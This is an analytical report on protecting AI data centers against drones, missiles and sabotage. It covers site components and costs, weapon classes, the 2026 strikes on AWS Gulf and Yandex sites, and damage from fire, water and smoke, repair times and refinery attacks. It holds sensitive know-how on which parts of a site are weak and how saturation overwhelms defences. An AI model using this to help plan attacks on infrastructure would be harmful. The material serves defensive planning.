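# Protecting AI data centers against missiles, drones and sabotage

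## What is there to protect in an AI data center, and against what?

An AI data center is a site built mainly to train or run AI models on many thousands of specialized chips. The largest are now among the most expensive industrial installations in the world. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks these sites through satellite images, permits and company statements, covered 99 in late 2026, most of them in the United States. Together, their computing equipment could draw 15.7 gigawatts, compared with about 11 for New York City at its peak.

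In 2026 data centers also became targets in war. Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf in March, Russia struck data centers in Ukraine, and in October Ukrainian drones disabled three sites of the Russian internet company Yandex. Connor Martin argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that data centers are exposed because they are large, they stay in one place and their systems depend on one another. Owners and governments now have to decide how much protection to buy, which depends on what a site contains and which weapons could plausibly reach it.

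### From the fence to the chips

A large site's substation stands near its edge, where transformers lower the voltage of grid power to a level the buildings can use. Many new sites also have gas turbines on their own land, often because the wait for a grid connection is long. Even these sites almost always join the grid eventually, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, so they need a substation too.

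Backup generators usually stand in rows beside the buildings and burn diesel. They take over when the main supply fails, and batteries supply power until the engines are running. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, plans for one data center in Project Rainier, the program under which Amazon supplies computing to the AI company Anthropic, include 238 such generators. Not every operator installs this much backup. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the company chose a site in Atlanta with very reliable grid power and left out on-site generation and battery backup for the AI chips, which saved money and building time.

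The cooling plant is the most conspicuous part of many AI sites. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Liquid running through metal plates on the chips absorbs this heat and passes it to a water circuit, which carries it out to chillers or cooling towers. That last stage has to happen in the open air. Many of Amazon's buildings are an exception, because they cool the equipment with outside air and have no large external plant. Without cooling, the chips slow down and then have to stop, even if they are undamaged.

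The chips sit in halls inside the buildings, in steel racks a little over two meters tall. One common Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. The buildings are lightly constructed. A filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation describes one hall in Abilene as a single-story structure of 484,960 square feet with a steel frame and insulated metal panels. Warehouses are built the same way, to keep out the weather.

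Fiber-optic cables connect the racks to each other and the site to outside networks. In a data center that runs AI models for users, the outside links carry the answers back to them. Some companies also use these links to make distant sites work as one computer.

### What a campus costs

The Abilene campus belongs to Stargate, the building program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The developer Crusoe (2025) planned eight buildings with about 4 million square feet of floor space and a total power supply of 1.2 gigawatts. A typical older data center has about 100,000 square feet. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated in November 2026, the computing equipment can draw 824 megawatts and the campus cost about $31.2 billion. Most of the rest of the 1.2 gigawatts goes to cooling. Oracle, which owns the chips, said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings.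 Epoch AI estimates that the last two are running, based on how long the earlier ones took.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that Crusoe disclosed 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips per building, so the full campus would hold about 400,000. Together they would have the computing power of roughly a million H100s, the older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit.

Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, spreads its equipment over more, smaller buildings. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* put the campus at 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment and $39.3 billion in October 2026, with 18 buildings in operation. TelcoNews reports that each building has more than 200,000 square feet, which implies a total of at least 3.6 million. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reported that the site covers 1,200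 acres. The first seven buildings held nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in October 2025.

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is larger than both, at 1,246 megawatts in late November. Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity on one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so any list of this kind goes out of date quickly.

Power figures in this field need checking against each other. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars's article for the Modern War Institute at West Point is useful on the strategic importance of very large campuses, but it gives 150,000 megawatts for a training cluster of 100,000 chips, which is about a thousand times too high. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* cites a SpaceX securities filing that puts 110,000 Nvidia chips at about 210 megawatts.

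In Epoch AI's cost model, a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment: $26 billion for servers and network gear, and $12 billion for the buildings, land and utility works. Computing hardware therefore makes up about two thirds of the capital cost. The chips alone account for somewhat less, since that share also includes the rest of the servers and the network between them. For Abilene, the model implies roughly $21 billion of hardware in a $10 billion facility.

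Epoch AI's model is crude because it applies one rate to every site, regardless of the chips installed. DataCenterNews described New Carlisle as an $11 billion project when Epoch AI's rate gave $15.1 billion for the seven buildings then running. Amazon designs its own chips and may well pay less for them than the rate implies. Even with an error of that size, the contents of a data center would still cost far more than the building. The state filing estimates $292 million for the construction of one Abilene building, while Epoch AI's figure for the same building with everything in it is $3.9 billion, or about $8,000 per square foot.

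An owner would lose time as well as money. The first building at Abilene took about sixteen months to go from land clearing to full operation, even with chips already on order.

### One job or millions

An ordinary cloud site runs many unrelated programs, such as websites, email and payment systems, for many customers. Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers that share as little as possible with the other zones, so that one failure does not stop them all. If a building goes down, customers with copies of their data and software elsewhere can keep operating.

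Training sites work differently, as Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes. Each chip works on its own slice of the training data and shares its results with all the others, and then they all update the model at the same moment. Mark Russinovich, a senior engineer at the company, points out that a slow or blocked part anywhere holds up the whole job while the other chips sit idle. This is also why designers put the chips as close together as they can. At Microsoft's Atlanta site, the racks draw about 140 kilowatts each, and the building has two stories to shorten the cables. Packing the chips together speeds up training but makes the site less likely to survive an attack.

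So damage to a small part of a training site can idle a much larger part that is still intact. But developers save the state of a training run at regular intervals, so if it is interrupted they lose time and computing but keep the model. The interruption also doesn't take down any bank's payment system.

In practice the two kinds of site overlap. Microsoft has linked Atlanta to a sister site in Wisconsin over its own fiber network, so that both can work on one training job. Many AI data centers also spend much of their time on inference, or running finished models for users. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that Project Rainier spans three states and that most of its chips do inference. Inference consists of separate requests, which a company can in principle send to another site if it has one with spare capacity.

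### The weapons

Small drones are the lightest threat from the air. Most have four rotors and run on batteries, and a pilot steers them through a camera. They carry a few kilograms at most and have a short range, so someone has to bring them close to the site first.

A one-way attack drone is an unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead and destroys itself on its target. The best-known model is Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia builds as the Geran-2. It is small, with delta wings and a propeller at the back. Early versions used satellite navigation to fly a preset route to fixed coordinates, which is enough to attack a building.

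Published figures for the Shahed agree on speed and range but differ on the warhead's weight. *Shahed-131 and 136*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists a payload of 20 to 50 kilograms, while Reed (2026), in *Iran’s Shahed-136 One-Way Attack Drone*, gives 40 to 90. Part of the difference probably comes from changes to the weapon. Russia began with a warhead of a little over 50 kilograms and later fitted some drones with one of about 90, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*.

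The commonly cited price of $20,000 to $50,000 is uncertain. Phenomenal World (2026) traces it to rough guesses that reporters have repeated. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* uses $35,000 and notes that estimates vary.

A cruise missile is guided, powered by an engine, and stays in the atmosphere for its whole flight, often at low altitude. It is several times as fast as a Shahed and carries perhaps ten times the explosive. A ballistic missile burns its rocket motor only for the first few minutes, climbs high, and then falls toward its target at several times the speed of sound. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran* notes that both cost far more than a Shahed.

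The second row of the table describes one weapon, the Shahed-136. The values for small drones and missiles are order-of-magnitude figures for classes that include dozens of models.

| Threat | Speed | Range | Warhead | Cost of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | 50–150 km/h | up to about 20 km | up to a few kg | hundreds to a few thousand dollars |
| One-way attack drone (Shahed-136) | about 180 km/h | 1,000–2,500 km | 20–90 kg, by version and source | $20,000–50,000 |
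| Cruise missile | 700–1,000 km/h | several hundred to about 2,500 km | 200–500 kg | about $1 million to several million |
| Ballistic missile (short and medium range) | several thousand km/h | 300–3,000 km | 500–1,000 kg | about $1 million to many millions |
| Sabotage on the ground | – | wherever people can get access | what people can carry or drive in | varies widely |

A weapon's speed matters to a defender mostly because it determines how much warning there is. A Shahed drone launched from 1,000 kilometers away is in the air for more than five hours. A cruise missile covers the same distance in a little over an hour, and a ballistic missile in about ten minutes.

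Drones and cruise missiles are becoming hard to tell apart. Russia now fits some of its drones with jet engines. The Geran-4 flies at up to 500 kilometers per hour, carries a warhead of 50 or 90 kilograms and has a range of up to 450 kilometers, according to Ukrainian intelligence figures reported by the defense publisher Janes. The Geran-5 reaches 600 kilometers per hour and can strike nearly 1,000 kilometers away, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia’s Jet-Powered Geran-5 Drone Can Fly 600 km/h, Carry 90 kg Warhead*, and CSIS describes its body as closer to a cruise missile's than to a Shahed's. Defenses that rely on attack drones being slow may soon become ineffective.

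Sabotage includes break-ins, damage to the power or fiber lines that lead to a site, and attacks by insiders. Many people have access to a campus while it is under construction. Crusoe expected nearly 5,000 people a day at Abilene, from many firms, and Epoch AI considers it hard to vet everyone on projects of this size. Saboteurs can also use small drones. *Drone Primer* (2026), from the Vandenberg Coalition, an American foreign-policy group, found that in two recent operations drones significantly increased the damage that a small number of special forces could do behind enemy lines.

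### The terms of defense

Passive defense, or hardening, limits damage without shooting at anything. It includes walls, netting, burial, wide spacing between buildings and careful layout. A wall needs no warning or crew, and it works from the start of a war. But builders have to design it for a particular size of warhead, and a screen that stops a small drone won't stop a ballistic missile.

Active defense means detecting an incoming weapon and stopping it with gunfire, jamming, a laser, microwaves or an interceptor (a missile or drone fired to destroy the weapon). It can stop weapons that no affordable wall would withstand, but it needs sensors, trained people, legal authority to fire and a stock of ammunition.

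Active defense may cover a single site (point defense), as a gun beside a data center does, or a whole region (area defense), as long-range missile batteries around a city do. Under area defense, a data center shares the cover with the region's airports, power stations and homes. The choice affects cost considerably, because point defense at each of Epoch AI's 99 sites would require 99 sets of equipment and crews, most of which would never fire. Area defense avoids some of that duplication, but its commanders may have to choose which places to protect.

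An attacker can try to saturate either kind by sending more weapons at once than the defense can engage. CSIS's *Drone Saturation*, which draws on Russia's Shahed attacks, concludes that mobile anti-drone units and point defense of airfields will not be enough against saturation.

Analysts often use the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender spends to stop a weapon divided by what the attacker spends on it. A $1 million interceptor fired at a $35,000 Shahed drone gives an unfavorable ratio of about 29, but this leaves out the value of what the drone would have hit, which is unusually high at a data center. One Abilene building with its contents costs as much as some 110,000 Shaheds. A single drone would not destroy the whole building, but damage equal to just one percent of its value, about $39 million, would be many times the price of the interceptor. The ratio matters more over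 a long campaign, when the defender may run out of interceptors before the attacker runs out of drones.

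## What happened when data centers were struck in 2026, and why was the damage so large?

Between March and October 2026, drones and missiles hit data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain, Iran, Ukraine and Russia. Fire, water from firefighting, power cuts and probably smoke added to the losses from the explosions, and repairs took far longer than the operators first expected. Amazon's first estimate for its sites in the Gulf was "at least a day", but six months later it told some customers that their data was gone.

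Most of these sites were ordinary cloud or bank data centers, so they are imperfect evidence about AI data centers. The closest matches are two of the sites that Ukraine attacked, where Yandex kept three supercomputers for training language models.

### The Gulf and Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has cloud regions in two of those states, the UAE and Bahrain. At 4:51 p.m. local time on March 1, one of the UAE region's three availability zones lost power and network connections. AWS at first attributed this to a local power problem, according to *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), an incident log from Alkira, a networking company that depends on AWS. A second zone was without power by the next day, according to a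 similar log from the software company Red Hat, *AWS Outage* (2026). 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that about 60 AWS services were down after "objects" hit the data centers and caused sparks and fire.

Late on March 2, AWS identified drone strikes as the cause, in a statement that Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces in full. Drones had hit two of its facilities in the UAE directly, and another had struck close to one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and in some cases water from firefighting caused further damage. The third UAE zone kept running, but some of its services were disrupted because they relied on the other two. Customers in both regions had trouble with rented servers, file storage, databases and other functions that most cloud software needs.

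In the first weeks of the war, Emily Harding judged in CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* that the damage was moderate and the disruption extensive, reaching from banking to consumer services. The damage turned out to be worse than she first thought.

Harding also describes a strike on March 11 on a data center in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah. It held salary records for Iran's army and for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the country's parallel military force. The strike disrupted military pay, and the bank's online services stopped working at least temporarily. The same day, a news outlet affiliated with the IRGC published a list of 29 technology sites in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE that Iran planned to hit. The sites belonged to Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Google, Nvidia and Oracle.

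Meanwhile, the outlook for Amazon's regions worsened. On March 2, AWS expected recovery to take at least a day, according to *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a log kept by MongoDB, a database company whose service runs on AWS. By March 26, MongoDB's customers could no longer modify their databases in Bahrain, and by April 1 those databases had stopped working. Customers could not move them to another region or restore them from backups. On April 30, AWS said recovery would take several months. It described the UAE region as unable to reliably support customers' applications, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

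New strikes explain at least part of the decline in Bahrain. On April 1 Iranian missiles hit and started fires at the Hamala headquarters of Batelco, the country's main telecom operator, which hosts AWS equipment, according to Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* (2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) dates the failure of a second Bahrain zone to April, but the trouble seems to have begun some days earlier, based on MongoDB's log. Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*.

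On April 2 the IRGC also claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai, but this remains unconfirmed. That month Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and included a map of the site. Stargate UAE is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt AI data center under construction near Abu Dhabi, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The site resembles Abilene far more than it resembles the cloud sites that Iran hit in March.

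A ceasefire that began on June 17 collapsed after about three weeks. Iran then hit Bahrain again, this time claiming to use cruise missiles. The conflict monitor Armed Conflict Location and Event Data recorded strikes on a data center at Askar on July 18 and 21 and on another at Zallaq on July 24, ICT Business reports. Batelco runs the Askar site, which houses AWS equipment. The IRGC announced on July 21 that it had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain, but nobody could verify this at the time, according to Aaj TV's *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026).

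Satellite images later supported part of the claim. OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show* summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that compared the IRGC's pictures with independent ones from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. The independent images show damage at both sites, but at about ten meters per pixel they are too coarse to show whether the equipment inside survived.

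The July strikes had no visible effect on Amazon's services because the company had already moved its customers elsewhere (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*). In March, a single drone had disrupted a working zone even though it missed its building. The effect of a strike evidently depends as much on whether the site is in use as on the weapon.

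### Which data Amazon lost for good

On September 15, AWS posted two updates about permanent data loss. It could not restore data "hosted exclusively in mec1-az2", the UAE zone that failed first on March 1, or data held exclusively in its Bahrain region. Markovic quotes both updates, and StatusGator, an outage tracker, carries the UAE update word for word. The press described the updates in different ways, but InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) gives the same two limits, and Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) names the same locations.

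Customers with a second copy in another country still had their data. AWS was still trying to recover data from the other two UAE zones, mec1-az1 and mec1-az3, and had not declared it lost.

Other accounts are less precise. Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, describes data loss in both countries without these limits. It also quotes AWS's remark that the damage exceeded what services spread over several zones can withstand, as if this covered both regions, while InfoQ applies the remark only to Bahrain. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* reports data loss in one UAE zone and all of Bahrain's zones, which matches AWS's updates if "data" means data with no copy elsewhere.

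The headline about strikes "deleting" data in September is also misleading about when the data was lost. MongoDB had been telling its customers since April 1 that data held only in Bahrain could not be recovered, five months before AWS confirmed that the loss was permanent.

AWS described mec1-az1 as working normally on March 2 but listed it among the affected zones in September, without explaining what had changed. It also gave no figure for the data lost. Most customers had restored their operations in other regions from backups or data they could still copy, so the permanent loss probably fell on a minority who had kept everything in one place.

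### Ukraine and Russia

Russia struck data centers in Ukraine in September and again in October. By September 28, Meduza was reporting that the attacks were continuing and that Russia called them a "mandatory digital detox".

Ukraine's campaign against Yandex began soon afterwards. Yandex runs Russia's main search engine, along with email, taxis, deliveries, payments and a cloud service that many other companies use. Drones hit its data center at Sasovo, in the Ryazan region, on the night before October 8. They hit Kaluga the following night, and a site near Vladimir in the early hours of October 11.

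Each strike caused outages across the Russian internet. People could not call a taxi, order a delivery, make payments or check their email. Banks, news sites and retailers that stored their data with Yandex also went down, including the supermarket chain Magnit and the fast-food chain Vkusno i Tochka. The attacks targeted three of Yandex's six major data centers and completely shut two of them, Sasovo and Vladimir. Yandex Cloud then went into emergency mode, which the analyst Eldar Murtazin took to mean that the company had no spare capacity left.

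Meduza attributes the scale of the outage to Russia's dependence on one company, Yandex, for too much of its data storage, and to Yandex's failure to plan for drones. Yandex had rehearsed losing one site, but not three. In the Gulf, similarly, standard cloud redundancy failed because several sites were damaged at once, according to Christian (2026) in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

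On October 14 a strike followed on a data center of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, in the Saratov region.

Yandex gave its first full account of lost data on November 10. It had restored access to 97.16 percent of customer data but could not recover the remaining 2.84 percent, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). The company said that the equipment was too badly damaged and that the affected customers had not kept backups in its cloud.

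The percentages could be shares of all customer data in Yandex Cloud, which is one way to read the Yandex statement that Meduza quotes. The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) describes them as shares of only the data that the strikes affected. If that is right, the loss is smaller, because some customers' data was at sites that Ukraine never hit.

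Yandex has since opened new availability zones at undisclosed locations and turned on backups by default, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reports that by December 2 the company had restored access to 99.99 percent of the files on Disk, its online storage service.

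| Date (2026) | Site | Weapon | Physical damage | Services lost | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1–2 | Two AWS sites, UAE | Drones | Structural damage, fire, loss of power, water | About 60 AWS services; banking and consumer services | Data held only in one zone lost; AWS replacing equipment (September) |
| March 1–2 | AWS site, Bahrain | Drone, near miss | Damage to infrastructure | One zone, later the whole region | Data held only in Bahrain lost; next update due in early 2027 |
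| March 11 | Bank Sepah, Tehran | – | – | Military pay, online banking | – |
| April 1 | Batelco headquarters, Hamala, Bahrain (hosts AWS) | Missiles | Fires | AWS region offline by this date | As for AWS Bahrain |
| April 2 | Oracle, Dubai | – | Claimed by the IRGC, unconfirmed | – | – |
| July 18, 21 and 24 | Askar and Zallaq, Bahrain | Cruise missiles, according to the IRGC | Visible in satellite images | None visible; customers had already left | As for AWS Bahrain |
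| September–October | Data centers in Ukraine | – | – | – | – |
| October 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Drones | Whole site shut down | Taxis, payments, email, many other companies' sites | 97.16% of cloud customer data restored (November) |
| October 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | Drones | Damaged equipment | As above | As above |
| October 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Drones | Whole site shut down | As above; cloud in emergency mode | As above |
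| October 14 | Sberbank, Saratov region | – | – | – | – |

### How fire, water and smoke ruin equipment

A one-way attack drone carries a warhead weighing tens of kilograms. The blast and fragments tear through light roof and wall panels and wreck the racks, cables and pipes nearby. They would not reach most of a single hall at Abilene, which covers about eleven acres, but the damage spreads in other ways.

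Loss of power usually comes first, and it was what AWS's customers noticed on March 1. A strike can cut cables or damage switchgear, the equipment that distributes electricity around a site. Fire crews also normally want all power off, including generators, before they spray water into a building. Batteries keep the servers running for only a few minutes. A sudden power cut leaves most servers intact, but they lose the contents of their working memory and cannot restart until engineers have checked the supply and the cooling. Damage in one part of a building can therefore shut down all of it. At a training site, the shutdown would also stop the job in every other building working on it.

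Fire destroys hardware outright. Cable insulation, plastics, backup batteries and diesel all burn, and a drone that has not flown its full range brings leftover fuel. Many data centers can flood a room with gas to smother a fire without harming the electronics. This works only in a closed room, so it is of little use once the roof has a hole in it, and firefighters then have to use water.

Water short-circuits any equipment that still has power. In equipment without power, it leaves salts and dirt that slowly corrode the metal contacts on the boards. It also runs into areas that the fire never reached. Technicians can sometimes save wet boards by drying and cleaning them soon enough. AWS confirmed water damage at some of its sites but did not say how much equipment it lost this way.

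Smoke may reach further than either. Four computing specialists explained how in an interview with the Russian science outlet T-invariant, which Meduza republished as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). Yandex's halls use direct free cooling, in which fans pull in outside air, filter it and blow it past the servers. If a fire is burning nearby, that air carries soot and ash. Much depends on the condition of the filters, but fine particles that get through settle on the circuit boards.

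Soot is largely carbon, which conducts electricity. The metal tracks on a modern circuit board are so close together that a few particles can bridge two of them, causing a short circuit that can burn out the board. Smoke is also corrosive, because burning cable insulation often gives off hydrogen chloride, which forms acid with moisture and eats into copper tracks and solder joints. Corrosion can continue for weeks, so a server that starts normally after a fire may still fail later.

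An operator can close the air intakes when smoke appears, but in a hall with no other cooling, the servers overheat within minutes and have to shut down. A shutdown is a much smaller loss than contaminated circuit boards. Amazon also cools many of its buildings with outside air, so owners outside Russia face the same choice.

The specialists thought that liquid-cooled equipment would do better in a fire. Since the liquid carries off most of the heat, much less air has to pass over the boards. If the building also sends its heat to outdoor coolers through a closed water circuit, it has little need to draw in much outside air.

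Yandex said in the summer of 2026 that it had begun to introduce liquid cooling, but the specialists doubted that it had finished installing it at every site. Its version would give only partial protection against smoke. A cabinet beside the servers takes heat from the liquid and releases it into the hall's air, so smoke can still get in if the hall is cooled with outside air. Liquid cooling also has weaknesses, since a broken pipe leaks onto the equipment below and a rack without coolant has to stop almost at once. Liquid cooling plausibly reduces smoke damage, but this claim is based on how the systems work and on the specialists' judgment, not on a comparison of burned halls.

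The way cloud companies store files also contributed to the data loss. Their systems typically cut a file into fragments, add some spare ones and spread them over many machines, often in several zones. The system can rebuild the file unless more fragments are missing than there were spares. Beyond that point the file is unreadable, even if most of it survives on undamaged disks. AWS's remark about damage beyond what its multi-zone services can withstand probably refers to this. It would explain why even customers who had used those services lost data in Bahrain.

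AI developers are less exposed to this kind of loss. A finished model, or the saved state of a training run, fits on a few disks. A company can keep copies on other continents at little cost, but replacing the chips is much harder.

### Did Yandex lose its supercomputers?

What happened to Yandex's three supercomputers is the best available evidence on whether drones can ruin AI chips on a large scale, but accounts of it conflict. Sasovo housed Chervonenkis, the most powerful supercomputer Russia has publicly disclosed, and Lyapunov, which ranks third. Galushkin was at Vladimir. The machines are small by current standards, with fewer than 4,000 Nvidia chips between them when Yandex presented them in 2021, compared with about 50,000 newer ones in each building at Abilene.

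All three supercomputers were out of service by October 15, when Meduza published the T-invariant interviews. The specialists were convinced that the strikes had seriously damaged Yandex's computing capacity. According to the article, fire and smoke had probably seriously damaged all three machines, with soot entering through the outside-air cooling. This was inferred from the design of the halls and the fact that there had been fires.

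Yandex contradicted this eleven days later, saying that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to more secure locations, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). The company added that they would resume training language models "once brought back online", so they were not yet running on October 26.

Yandex has inspected the hardware, but it has strong reasons to reassure customers and investors and to deny Ukraine a success. Satellite images, which helped to confirm the damage in Bahrain, cannot show soot on a circuit board. Yandex moved the machines, which suggests that it considers most of the hardware usable, so a total loss now looks unlikely. Some boards may still have failed, or may yet fail from corrosion, and only the machines' return to normal work would confirm that they are unharmed.

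Even by Yandex's account, the attacks took the country's most powerful known supercomputer out of use for more than two weeks. The company has also admitted critical damage to the storage equipment that held the lost customer data. So the strikes certainly ruined hardware at Yandex's sites, but it is unclear whether that included any AI chips.

### How long repairs take

Services return long before buildings are repaired. In the Gulf, AWS changed its storage software to work with the remaining equipment and routed traffic around the damaged sites, while customers moved to other regions. Yandex had restored nearly all of its recoverable cloud data within a month of the third strike. Neither recovery required repairing a hall. An AI developer with spare chips elsewhere could also resume work early, but few have tens of thousands of idle chips.

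Published times for physical repair are rough. Building a new hall takes more than a year, as the first one at Abilene did. Repairing a damaged hall should be quicker if the frame and foundations are sound, though crews first have to make the building safe and clear it. In September, six months after the strikes, AWS was still replacing infrastructure in the UAE. For Bahrain, it promised only another update in early 2027.

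The war caused some of this delay. The site at Askar was hit twice within four days in July, and an owner has little reason to install new servers while the site could be hit again. Repairs may therefore take less time after a single attack in an otherwise peaceful country than they have in the Gulf.

Electrical equipment can take longer to replace than the building takes to rebuild. Manufacturers make large transformers to order, and buyers in many countries have been waiting two years or more because power companies and new data centers are ordering them at the same time. Switchgear and big generators often take around a year. Amazon and Yandex did not specify in their statements which electrical equipment the strikes destroyed, so it is hard to tell how much these waits are delaying their repairs. An owner who keeps a spare transformer in storage avoids the wait for a new one, which is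 the longest of these.

Replacement servers for Yandex could take up to six months to be delivered, according to unnamed people in the industry cited by the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) and Meduza's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drone strikes* (2026) both took this estimate from the same Kommersant article. Installation and testing would take more time. Specialists interviewed by T-invariant expected that cleaning soot from boards would take months and that replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years.

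The gap between six months and several years is largely due to export controls. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies banned the sale of advanced chips and servers to Russia. The American rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, including Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. Yandex therefore can't order from Nvidia or any major Western server maker.

Russian companies still get such hardware through traders in other countries, who buy it and ship it on. This works reasonably well for small batches of ordinary servers but poorly for rebuilding a supercomputer, which needs thousands of matching chips and the network equipment to connect them. Each trader adds a markup and can usually supply only limited numbers. Customs officers may seize a shipment, and governments add traders to their sanctions lists, so a route that worked once may close. The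 buyer also gets no warranty or manufacturer support.

Russian factories cannot make chips of this class, and Chinese manufacturers cannot meet the demand from their own market. Other Russian companies are looking for the same equipment. Industry sources expected the shortage of computing capacity and the cost of protecting sites to raise prices for servers and cloud services across the country.

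An American owner could order directly from Nvidia and would have the manufacturer's engineers on site. But an order to re-equip even one building at Abilene would compete with every other AI company's orders for the same product.

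## What do Ukraine's strikes on Russian refineries and airbases show?

Only a handful of data centers have been attacked from the air, nearly all of them since March 2026. Russian oil refineries provide a much longer record, because Ukraine has been attacking them with drones since 2022. Like data centers, they are large, expensive and impossible to move. For the first few years, Russia repaired most of the damage within weeks and lost little fuel. But in November 2026, refining fell to about half the previous month's level.

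In June 2025, in an operation known as Spiderweb, Ukraine launched small drones at Russian airbases from trucks parked nearby and destroyed bombers thousands of kilometers from the front.

### Counting the refinery attacks

Russia has classified nearly all data on its oil industry, so the figures come from outside estimates, unnamed industry sources or one of the two governments. Bloomberg counted 81 attacks on refineries in 2025, using statements by officials on both sides, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Strikes Cost Russian Oil Sector Over $13Bln in 2025, Insurers Say* (2026). The head of Ukraine's security service reported about 160 successful strikes that year, but he included oil production sites, so the two numbers don't necessarily conflict.

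Bloomberg had counted at least 114 more strikes on Russian refineries by October 22, 2026, over twice as many as in the same period of 2025, according to Командиры Провала's *114 ударов по НПЗ* (2026). August had at least 21, a monthly record at the time (Meduza, *Bloomberg*, 2026).

The longest series of strike counts, from the Polish-based outlet Vot Tak, totals 158 between February 2022 and May 2026, on at least 24 of the 33 refineries that process more than a million tons a year (EA WorldView, 2026). Vot Tak and Bloomberg may count strikes differently, but if Bloomberg's figure of 81 for 2025 is roughly right, most of the strikes have happened since the start of 2025.

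The attacks also spread to more plants. Reuters' *Ukraine doubles strikes on Russian oil refineries this year* (2026) counted 16 refineries hit between January and May 2026, compared with eight a year earlier. For the wave that began in late October, the counts differ slightly:

- 15 refineries in November, up to the 24th, according to Zoria (2026), in *From Rostov to Perm, Ukraine’s drones attacked 15 Russian refineries in November*
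- 16 major refineries between October 30 and November 25, by a Reuters count in Meduza's *Russia’s gasoline output fell by a quarter in November* (2026)
- at least 18 since late October, by a Bloomberg count in NV's *Russian oil refining drops to 20-year low* (2026)

The dates don't quite match, and Reuters counted only major plants. Russia has about 35 of those, so by any of these counts Ukraine attacked roughly half of them within a month.

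The number of attacks is a poor measure of the damage. An analyst quoted in bne IntelliNews' *How effective are Ukraine’s drone strikes at destroying Russian refinery production?* points out that six hits with 50 kilograms of explosive each are very different from one hit with 300 kilograms.

### How far the drones flew, and how many got through

In 2024 Ukraine could regularly strike only the refineries nearest the border. By late 2025 its drones flew farther and carried more, according to *Have Ukrainian Drones Really Knocked Out 38% of Russia’s Oil Refining Capacity?* (Vakulenko, 2025). In July 2026 they halted production at Russia's largest refinery, in the western Siberian city of Omsk, roughly 2,400 kilometers from Ukraine. *Russia’s Largest Oil Refinery Halts Production After Drone Attack, Sources Say* (The Moscow Times, 2026) called the attack one of the longest-range of the war.

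Some Russian companies had hoped that distance would protect their data centers. As early as 2023, they were considering moving data from Moscow to sites east of the Ural Mountains, according to *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026). But Omsk is east of the Urals, and so is Tyumen, where a drone damaged another refinery in July. A remote site gains some years of safety and longer warning, but it loses part of that advantage whenever the attacker's drones improve.

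The share of drones that got through is much less certain. Russia's defense minister said in December 2025 that air defenses were 97 percent effective. Ukraine was launching about 3,700 drones a month at the time, so if he was right, about 110 a month got through. But he had reason to exaggerate, and the figure covers all drones sent at Russia, including those that flew nowhere near a refinery.

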